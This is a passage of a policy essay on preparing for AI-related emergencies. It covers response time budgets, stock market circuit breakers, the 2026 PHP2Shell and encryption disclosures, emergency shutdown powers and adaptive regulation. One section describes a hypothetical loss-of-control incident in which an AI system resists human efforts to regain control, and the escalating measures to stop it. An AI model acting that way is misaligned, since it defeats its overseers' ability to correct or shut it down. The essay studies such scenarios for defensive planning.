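A correct warning can fail because it never reaches anyone with the power to act. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold because they feared that rubber seals would fail. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA officials, and the senior officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' advice. The seals failed and all seven astronauts died. At the time, NASA had been running a successful warning system for pilots for almost ten years.

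ASRS has a mild form of this weakness, because NASA can alert an airport to a hazard but cannot make it act. The system works partly because the FAA, which can make airports act, pays for it and uses its data. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but it does not let the office order a developer to change or withdraw a model. That may change, since the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). For now, anyone in the office who receives an urgent report has to find another official with the authority to act on it, which delays the response.

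## Building the capacity to respond in time

Acting on a warning takes somebody with the power to decide, people and equipment to carry out the decision, and a way to restore whatever the emergency interrupted.

### A time budget for each stage

A response has four stages: detecting a problem, deciding what to do, acting, and recovering. The first three make up the response time. Planners can decide how long these stages can take by estimating when the harm would become serious or permanent and working backwards from that date.

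Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break into a controller that many waterworks use. Evaluators expect anyone to be able to download an equally capable model in 180 days, when the adaptation buffer ends. Installing a fix everywhere takes 120 days because engineers have to visit every waterworks. That leaves 60 days for everything else, so planners might allow 20 days to confirm the finding and 10 to decide, and keep 30 in reserve. If officials take 60 days to decide, the work will finish 20 days late. If engineers install the fix at a steady pace, a sixth of the waterworks will still be exposed when the buffer ends.

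The reserve matters because delays add up. If each of the three stages has a 90% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all three do is only about 73%. Stages can overlap, since engineers can write the fix while officials are still deciding whom to warn. Each stage needs a named person in charge and a default action that takes effect automatically if the deadline passes without a decision.

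Recovery needs a separate budget, based on how long people can manage without a service. A hospital might cope for a week without its payroll system but only for an hour without its blood bank's records.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Planners also need a list of possible measures. Bernardi and colleagues suggest producing one by tracing how AI leads to harm. Developers create a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Society can adapt at any of the last three stages, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects.

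In one example, a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are deceptive messages tailored to their recipients. The criminal wants to break into an arms manufacturer's computers and sell its secrets to a foreign government, which could then copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses.

To avoid the attack, the manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment likely enough to deter criminals. To defend against it, the manufacturer can install software that flags suspicious emails, and let only a few employees open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal steals the files anyway, false documents planted among the real ones can make the files less useful to the buyer. The buyer may also need engineers who know things that the documents leave out, so the manufacturer's government can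 try to make working abroad less attractive to those engineers. Some remedies need as much preparation as defences do, such as the false documents, which have to be in place before the theft.

Bernardi and colleagues want society to repeat a three-step cycle. In this example, the first step is to assess the risk, using tests of how well new models write such emails, data on how people use those models, and reports of break-ins. The second is to compare possible measures by cost, likely effect and disruption to legitimate work. The third is to carry out the best ones and measure the results, which feed into the next assessment.

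That last measurement can show that a popular defence does little. Bernardi and colleagues include anti-phishing training for employees in their illustrative lists of defences, though they don't claim that every measure works. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Grant Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested such training on more than 19,000 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Employees who received the training fell for simulated attacks only 1.7% less often than those who did not.

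### Deciding in advance: stock market halts

Deciding is often the easiest stage to shorten, because people can do much of it beforehand. Stock exchanges have done this for decades with "circuit breakers", rules that stop all trading when prices fall by a set amount.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential commission recommended trading halts, and exchanges introduced them a year later. A fall of 250 points, then about 12%, would stop trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points would stop it for two. As the index rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage of it. Exchanges had raised the first threshold to 350 points by the time a fall first triggered a halt, in October 1997, but that was only about 4.5%. They switched to percentages the following year.

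The market-wide breaker next failed in the opposite direction, by not halting trading during the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow fell within minutes to about 9% below the previous day's close and then mostly recovered, but the first trigger was 10%. A much smaller breaker did help. According to the joint report of the two American market regulators, an automatic five-second pause in one important futures contract gave buyers time to return, after which the contract's price steadied and began to recover. Within weeks, regulators introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares, and in 2013 they lowered the market-wide triggers.

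| | United States, 1988 | United States, since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First halt | Dow down 250 points (about 12%): 1 hour | S&P 500 down 7%: 15 minutes | CSI 300 up or down 5%: 15 minutes |
| Second halt | Dow down 400 points: 2 hours | S&P 500 down 13%: 15 minutes | None |
| Close for the day | None | S&P 500 down 20% | CSI 300 up or down 7% |

The new American rules faced their first real test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The 7% trigger stopped trading for 15 minutes on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, three times within minutes of the opening. Shares ended three of those days lower than they had been at the halt, but never reached the 13% trigger. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The halts gave investors time to think, but the decline ended only on 23 March, when the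 Federal Reserve changed their minds by announcing that it would buy bonds without a fixed limit.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It took effect on 4 January 2016 and closed the market early that day. On 7 January it closed the market less than half an hour after the opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening. The triggers were too close together. After the first halt, prices had to fall only two more percentage points before trading ended for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had to do it immediately.

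Economists call this rush the magnet effect, and China's regulator blamed it for the failure. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen and colleagues) explains it with a mathematical model. Investors who have borrowed money to buy shares sell as the trigger approaches to avoid being stuck with them during a halt, which makes the halt more likely. The evidence from real markets is mixed. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho and colleagues, 2003) studied Taiwan, where no share could move more than a set percentage in a day. Prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but there was only weak evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. The effect probably depends on how much people expect to lose by being locked out of trading. The halt lasted for the rest of the day in China, compared with 15 minutes in the United States.

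AI companies and regulators could copy several features of the American rules: a trigger that nobody can dispute, a pause short enough to do little harm if it was unnecessary, and a large gap before the next step. The trigger is the hardest to copy because everyone can see the S&P 500 every second, but no comparable number exists for harm from AI. Automatic pauses therefore work best for narrow problems that computers can count, such as a sudden jump in fraudulent payments or in one customer's attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

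### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. In one of them, if a request hit PHP's memory limit while PHP was still preparing data, PHP could later treat the half-prepared data as valid.

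A developer noticed the first signs of a PHP security flaw in 2024, while repairing something that an outside audit had found. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the security team did not fix it then. Nobody yet knew how to turn the flaw into an attack, and every possible repair would have had serious side effects. The team decided by consensus, could not agree, and repeatedly started and stopped work. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays many of the developers, calls the delay a "structural failure". The team has since started deciding by majority. A deadline with a default action if the team could not agree would also have helped, since even an imperfect repair might have been better than none.

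AI-assisted research ended the stalemate. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme. On 11 August Calif reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. The Foundation immediately made the repair its top priority, but the public did not get the fix for another 71 days.

Part of the reason is that the PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations, such as Debian and Red Hat, must package before a fix reaches their users. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), an interview with one of the engineers who coordinated the repair, describes how the team gave these organisations the fix early and in confidence so that everybody could update at once. The team also helped companies such as Cloudflare prepare filters to block attacks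 on websites that were slow to update.

The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, when their catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack, which helped others to work out their own, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. In their announcement, quoted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026), they reserved the right to release even sooner if details became public or attacks began. This was a sensible trigger, but the maintainers could not have acted on it at once because the fix was still being packaged.

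The distributor Chainguard released the fix to its customers more than six hours early. Its chief executive said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replies that those reports do not hold up, and the Foundation complains that attackers could study the fix while everyone else waited for it. Amazon later gave Chainguard's argument some support. Its decoy servers had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October and several more in the early hours of 21 October, although Amazon could not tell whether any would have worked on a real website. Even so, a distributor that breaks an agreement to protect its own customers puts other distributors' customers at risk, and may not receive the next fix early.

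On the day of the release, companies and governments protected themselves by taking hundreds of websites offline, according to Greig. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes other operators who spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all and where to get the fix. An up-to-date list of an organisation's software is tedious to maintain, but it would have saved them most of that time.

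There were fewer early attacks than many people had feared. In the first 48 hours, the decoys described in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) received attack attempts from only nine internet addresses. A few days later, an attack succeeded against another researcher's decoy. Real victims came to light more slowly. Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) includes a report from the security company Dream, which on 25 October found signs that an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign had taken control of 25 servers, some in a system affiliated with the US government.

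Both preparation and luck contributed to this outcome. The PHP Foundation (2026) had announced a grant for a new security team in May, three months before Calif's report, so several people could work on the repair full time. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judges that the coordinated release worked but points out that the flaws were hard to exploit. On a busy website, other visitors' requests kept disturbing the conditions that an attack needed. A flaw that was easier to exploit, leaked a day before its fix, could have done far more damage even with the same preparation.

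Recovery is also far from complete. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on unsupported versions. Greig also cites an estimate from the security group Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable systems may never be fixed. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that PHP's maintainers repaired seven more critical flaws in November, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete.

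### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The PHP flaws were mistakes in one program, and its maintainers could correct them. Later that year, AI models found weaknesses that nobody can patch in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet.

Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The public first heard on 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had "promptly" told the US government and had consulted it about what to disclose and when. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also limited who could see the findings, tightened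 security around their most capable models, and said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The remedy already existed. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began looking for encryption that could resist quantum computers, and it published the first standards in 2024. The new weaknesses do not affect those standards, which rest on different mathematics, so work meant to protect against quantum computers also produced a defence against these weaknesses. This supports Wildavsky's argument that general resources are more useful than predictions, although the work began because of a prediction about quantum computers.

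The move to quantum-resistant encryption had lacked urgency. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as its goal for moving federal systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own move in several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. The NSA, which already had a deadline of 1 January for national security systems, told their operators to speed up at once. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

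The companies' new deadline, June 30, 2027, is almost seven months after the announcement and even longer after the discoveries. That is only just fast enough if rival developers are 6 to 12 months behind. Hospitals and small firms will take longer. No deadline protects messages that spies have already copied. If the old encryption fails, spies can read those messages even if the owners have since installed new encryption.

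Secrecy also causes problems. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the three agencies together found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true of a weakness that is serious but hard to exploit, but neither statement gives much help to an operator deciding which of 40 systems to replace first. Bitcoin owners cannot tell whether the mathematics protecting their coins is affected. The companies have not published the dates of discovery, so nobody outside can calculate how long the response took.

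The case for secrecy is still strong here, because publishing the method would help attackers immediately, while most defenders would need months of work to benefit from it. But this response depended on two companies choosing to report what they had found and on one government deciding who else should know. The next developer to find such a weakness may be in a country whose government would rather exploit it than help fix it.

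Replacing one kind of encryption with another also creates a new dependence, because most of the new standards rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Mathematicians or AI models might one day solve those problems too. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as a better measure of readiness than trust in any one algorithm. An organisation that can switch with a software update could respond to the next discovery in days, while one that has built an algorithm into its hardware might need years.

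### Early access for defenders

In both emergencies, defenders had powerful AI before most attackers did. Developers can arrange this by restricting models that are good at finding security flaws to people who will repair the flaws. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations that work in security can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The PHP Foundation scanned PHP's code with an earlier Mythos model in 2026 and used OpenAI's Daybreak Red to check reported flaws.

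Bernardi and colleagues recommend this kind of staged release. If the best models find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them, defenders may gain more from AI than attackers. The benefit depends on whom the developer admits. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance of letting an attacker use its access. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 39%, and with 500 it is over 99%. But a developer that admits only 50 will probably choose large technology companies and leave out the people who maintain a water utility's software. To help small organisations without giving them access to the model, the developer could scan their software and send them the results.

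Finding flaws is also easier than checking and repairing them. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that were mistaken, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a member of the small team reads every report and tries to reproduce the problem before judging it. AI helps sort the reports, but people still work on every repair.

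Finding flaws faster can therefore make matters worse for a while. If AI finds 30 real flaws a month in a program whose maintainers can repair 10, then after six months they have a list of 120 unrepaired flaws. Anyone could steal that list, or find the same flaws with a similar model. Tripling the number of repairs would do more good than finding another 30 flaws. Early-access programmes should also pay for repairs, and some money is becoming available. Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, and that its cybersecurity work will focus on organisations with few resources.

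A software fix protects only those who install it, and it reveals the flaw to attackers, who can compare the new version of the program with the old one. Dusch warns that AI has made it much quicker to turn that difference into an attack. Owners therefore have less time to update before attackers can exploit the flaw, which makes automatic updates more important than they used to be. Those updates need to go out in stages so that a faulty one, like CrowdStrike's, doesn't reach every customer at once.

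### Restricting or shutting down AI systems

In some emergencies, the danger may come from an AI system that has malfunctioned, that criminals are using, or that nobody can control any longer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a framework for the last case that treats accidents differently from deliberate resistance.

An accident might begin when many AI agents, each doing its own job, compete for electricity or money faster than people can follow. Disconnecting the agents from one another would end it. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, modelled on stock market halts and nuclear reactor shutdown systems, and thinks that companies and governments could install them now with little political difficulty. A system trying to keep control, by contrast, would adapt to whatever people did, so officials would need a planned series of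 stronger measures and would have to keep each in place until they had verified that the danger was over. The magnet effect supports treating the two cases differently, because a published trigger works less well against any person or machine with a reason to act before it goes off.

The measures range from monitoring more closely and isolating one system, to closing data centres and parts of the network, to cutting off electricity. Gruetzemacher accepts that cutting off electricity would do catastrophic damage and reserves it for threats to human survival. The framework is untested in an emergency on this scale, and it does not cover how officials would detect and confirm a loss of control. Those may be the hardest parts, because responding to a false alarm could do more harm than most real incidents.

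Existing law gives officials some of the necessary powers. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Because this power applies to products, it suits a dangerous model that has been on sale for a month better than an incident that is spreading by the hour. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which was written for emergencies, lets ministers make temporary regulations at once. These lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does.

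A law on AI emergencies could require higher authority for orders that would do more harm if they were mistaken. A company's duty officer might be able to suspend one model for an hour, a regulator to extend this to three days, and a minister to close a data centre for a week, with a court reviewing the closure during that week. The law should also name deputies, require a written reason, and say who compensates customers if the alarm was false. Without a rule on compensation, a duty officer might hesitate for fear of being blamed for the losses. Governments also need agreements with each other in advance, because a model that serves one country may run on computers in another. None of these orders would stop copies of an open-weight model from running on private machines.

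Officials will also hesitate if they expect a shutdown to hurt many people. Suppose a real incident would do $10 billion of damage, and shutting down a service to stop it would cost $1 billion. On average, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance that the incident is real exceeds 10%. If hospitals, banks and shops could manage without the service, the shutdown might cost only $100 million. The threshold would then fall to 1%, and officials could act on much weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher makes a similar argument for protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity, and calls such measures politically tractable. That may be optimistic, since governments often struggle to pay for spare capacity they hope never to use.

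Backups work when people have paid for them. Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity shortly after midday on 28 April 2025. Hospitals switched to generators, and grid operators, who had plans for restarting from nothing, restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. A generator replaces the electricity exactly, but few organisations have an equivalent for an AI service. A second supplier helps only if it does not depend on the same model or data centre. Without such a backup, people have to do the work themselves, and after a few years of relying on AI they may have forgotten how. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations would need enough staff who can schedule them by hand throughout the longest shutdown that officials are allowed to order.

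## Writing rules that can be revised quickly

Emergency powers let officials stop a harm for hours or weeks. If the harm keeps coming back, somebody has to change the rules that allowed it, but most legislatures write laws without planning for later changes. Governments have tried several forms of adaptive regulation, on dangers from air pollution to AI, with very uneven results.

### Reviewing a rule on a fixed schedule

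The simplest way to keep rules current is to set a deadline for reviewing them. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its national air quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent committee of scientists. The standards cover six common pollutants, including ozone, lead and fine particles. The agency has to revise any standard that no longer protects public health.

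The EPA has usually missed the deadline. It finished reviewing the ozone standard in 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015 and 2020, so the average gap was about eight years and the longest was fourteen. It was slower with lead, setting a limit in 1978 and not changing it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90 percent. It finished several reviews only because health or environmental groups had sued and a court had set a date.

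Missing the deadline has no automatic consequence, since the old standard stays in force. Congress could have chosen a different default. For example, if the agency was a year late, the scientific committee's recommendation could take effect until the agency made its own decision. Officials who disliked the recommendation would then have a reason to finish on time.

A review also needs new evidence. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, looked for American health, safety and environmental programmes that both committed in advance to re-examining their rules and organised the research needed to do so. Their initial survey found only a handful, including the regulation of fine particles in air. In 1993, a Harvard study of more than 8,000 adults in six cities found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Industry groups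 disputed this, so the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and vehicle manufacturers fund jointly, had independent researchers reanalyse the data. The reanalysis confirmed the main result in 2000. Meanwhile, Congress funded a large research programme on particles, which later reviews drew on.

California's SB 53 partly follows this model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes it as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence about AI's risks for later policies. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature still has to pass any change.

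When revisions are slow, speeding them up can shorten delays more than reviewing rules more often. Suppose an agency starts a review every *T* months and takes *R* months to change a rule. New evidence can arrive at any time, so the next review starts *T*/2 months later on average, and the average delay before the new rule is *T*/2 + *R* months. With annual reviews and an 18-month revision, that is 24 months. Reviewing every six months cuts the delay to 21 months, while revising in nine months cuts it to 15.

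### Adjusting a treaty without ratifying it again

Treaties are usually even slower to change than laws, because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. But members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers without ratification, by making an "adjustment" that binds every member, including any that voted against it.

A country that wants an adjustment has to circulate its proposal at least six months before a meeting. The members try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others, so neither group can force an adjustment on the other. The adjustment takes effect six months after the United Nations formally notifies the members.

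The members of the Montreal Protocol adopted adjustments at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, always by consensus. The original 1987 treaty would only have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries.

The London meeting of June 1990 produced both an adjustment and an ordinary amendment. The adjustment took effect in March 1991, a little over 8 months later. The amendment, which added new chemicals to the treaty, did not take effect for more than 25 months, and at first it bound only the countries that had ratified it.

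The ozone treaty's adjustment procedure is faster than amending the treaty, but it still takes about a year from proposal to effect and applies only to chemicals already on the treaty's list. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), were not on it. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Countries first proposed controlling them under the treaty in 2009 and agreed to an amendment in 2016, which took effect in 2019. An AI treaty that let officials adjust one number, such as a limit on computing power, would have the same weakness if the danger began to depend on something else. A similar procedure also might not work for AI because AI lacks some of the conditions that favoured the ozone treaty.

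### Triggers and if-then commitments

A trigger can change how strict a rule is without waiting for a review or a vote. Fisheries have long used triggers. Under an American rule for Pacific sardines, the main commercial fishery closes when scientists estimate that the stock has fallen below 150,000 tonnes. It closed in 2015 without a new debate over the threshold. It was still closed ten years later, so the trigger stopped the fishing but came too late, or was too weak, to bring the fish back.

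AI companies use triggers, often called if-then commitments, in their safety policies. For example, a company might promise that if a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release that model until particular safeguards are in place. Sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Xavier recommends similar triggers for public bodies, so that stricter access controls or an independent review would start automatically when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appeared.

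Anthropic's policy has a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning two years of normal progress in one. A substantial part of the doubling must plausibly come from automation rather than from extra staff or computing power. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

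Anthropic announced on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met this threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Two earlier versions of the filing help explain why. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

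Acting on expectations makes sense when measurements arrive late. Test scores reflect research that finished months ago, so a company that waits for them will apply its precautions to work it has already done. Measurements also would not have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR calculated a 1.97-fold speed-up, within 2% of the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by mid-July. METR also found that much of the evidence it was not allowed to publish had several plausible interpretations.

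However, outsiders cannot check an expectation. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and the company redacted METR's account of its forecasts. Anthropic made the cautious choice by declaring the threshold met, but a less careful company could use the same wording to say year after year that it expects nothing worrying. One remedy would be to give each forecast to an outside evaluator, who could report a year later how accurate it had been.

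What a company does after reaching a threshold also matters. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. According to Zinner, under the current policy the company plans to record critical development activity, use AI to look for threats from both staff and AI systems, improve its security and test its models' alignment systematically. The more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" them alone. Competition makes this understandable, but a threshold that mainly leads to more monitoring protects people less than one that stops work.

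Companies can also revise their triggers whenever they like. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect in ten weeks, on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026, and published marked-up copies showing each change. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 still lets a large developer weaken its safety framework, but the developer has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change.

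Some researchers want the companies to use the same trigger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would promise not to pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without changing their pretraining loss.

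### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Normally the people who want to change a law must assemble a majority, but under a sunset clause the people who want to keep it must do so. A bad early rule can therefore lapse even if nobody would have bothered to repeal it, which makes sunset clauses attractive to governments that have to legislate before they have much evidence.

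An expiry date can also remove a good rule by accident. After 2007 the US government inspected security at chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from, about 3,200 of them by 2023. The law behind the programme was due to expire in July 2023. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a single senator blocked a quick vote and the Senate ran short of time. The inspections stopped, although nobody had shown that the plants were safe.

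Legislatures may also renew a law without much thought. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, were set to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. A sunset clause is more likely to produce a real decision if the law also pays for an independent evaluation due some months before the vote. A short automatic extension would keep protective rules from lapsing by accident while the legislature finished its work.

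### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a new product on real customers, for a limited time and under supervision, before meeting all the usual requirements. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first well-known one in 2016. It received 146 applications for the first two groups and accepted 50, and 41 companies went on to run tests. Each company needed a plan for ending its test early without leaving customers worse off.

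*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the sandbox's effects. Companies entered the sandbox in successive groups, so the researchers could compare those that had already entered with similar ones that had not. Companies raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their probability of raising any capital rose by about 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The researchers think investors learned more about these companies from the regulator's scrutiny and worried less about what the rules would be.

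None of this measures protection, because a company can attract investors and still sell its customers something harmful. To find out whether the sandbox made people safer, someone would have to compare complaints and losses among customers of companies that used it with those among customers of similar companies that did not. It would also help to know how often the regulator changed a rule because of what it learned in a test, since such changes are the main reason to count a sandbox as adaptive regulation.

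Small tests also miss rare harms. If 1,000 people try an AI financial adviser and none of them is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, about 5% of tests with 1,000 people would find no cases. If 10 million people then used the product, 30,000 of them could be seriously harmed. A sandbox is good for finding common problems cheaply, but a regulator still has to monitor the product after release.

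### How a computing threshold ages

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both use the computing power that went into training a model to decide which models need the most oversight. Such a threshold is useful because developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts, can measure it precisely, and cannot easily argue about what the number means. Tests of dangerous abilities come later and are easier to dispute.

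The two laws have different numbers and count differently:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | Computing meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and making synthetic training data | The original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification |
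| Effect of crossing it | The developer must notify the European Commission and normally accept stricter duties | The model counts as a "frontier model", and its developer must publish a report when releasing it |
| Models below it | The Commission can designate a model anyway | No power to designate |
| Who can change the number | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object | The legislature |

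The method of counting compute can decide whether a law applies to a model. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, neither stage alone reaches California's threshold, but the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ does, so SB 53 applies to the model.

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ operations (also reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, and that the company added that many of the models used "considerably less".

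McCandlish's answer matters because SB 53 counts later training too. By Anthropic's figures, most of its 2026 models therefore don't meet SB 53's definition of a frontier model. Some could still meet it if Anthropic built them on older models and left the computing used to train those out of its figures, since SB 53 also counts the original training run. Outsiders can only guess which models meet the definition. One commenter on backslashN's post thinks the largest, Fable and Mythos, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations.

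SB 53 covers Anthropic as a company because it applies to any developer that has trained at least one frontier model. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. But developers must publish a report on a new release only if it is a frontier model, and the definition of a reportable incident also mostly depends on frontier models. Anthropic publishes reports on its smaller models anyway. A company that preferred not to could release a very capable model below the frontier threshold and disclose much less.

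A model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations is still above the European threshold. Some Claude models may be below 10²⁵, but the European count includes the computing used to make synthetic data, which could bring a model that is just under the threshold above it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough or has enough users. The European rule will therefore probably remain effective longer than the Californian one, partly because its threshold is lower but mainly because it does not rely on the threshold alone.

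These thresholds become outdated because developers learn to get more out of the same computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 27 months. With a halving time of four months, the same drop would take just over 13 months. The number in SB 53 was already more than two years old when the law took effect in January 2026, because President Biden had used it in an executive order of October 2023.

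California could lower its threshold to 10²⁵, but by the same arithmetic this would gain only another 13 to 27 months. It would also cover smaller developers as computing became cheaper. The deeper problem, Xavier points out, is that training scale no longer explains progress by itself. Models also improve when they use more computing power on each question, and neither law counts that.

A better design would use computing power only to decide which models to examine first, then base the stricter duties on what the examination found. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests regulating companies instead of models, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. That would ease the problem with the smaller Claude models, because a large developer would have the same duties for all its important models. It might miss a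 small company that copied a leading model cheaply, so a regulator would still want the power to designate such a company for regulation.

The stakes are higher for international agreements, because many proposals rely on inspectors monitoring large clusters of AI chips. If a dangerous model needs less computing power than negotiators assumed, somebody could train it on a cluster too small to be monitored. backslashN fears this may soon be possible. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities need, which could still be much more than most Claude models used. An agreement would need a way to lower its computing limit as methods improved, much as the Montreal Protocol's members brought forward their dates for phasing out CFCs.

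### The case against frequent revision

Companies making long-term investments need to know which rules they will face. The United States gave wind farms a tax credit that expired every few years unless Congress renewed it. Developers built about 13 gigawatts in 2012, rushing to finish before the credit expired at the end of December. Congress renewed it within days, but developers built only about 1 gigawatt in 2013 because few had risked planning new projects. Frequent revision can also favour large companies, which can pay staff to follow every draft.

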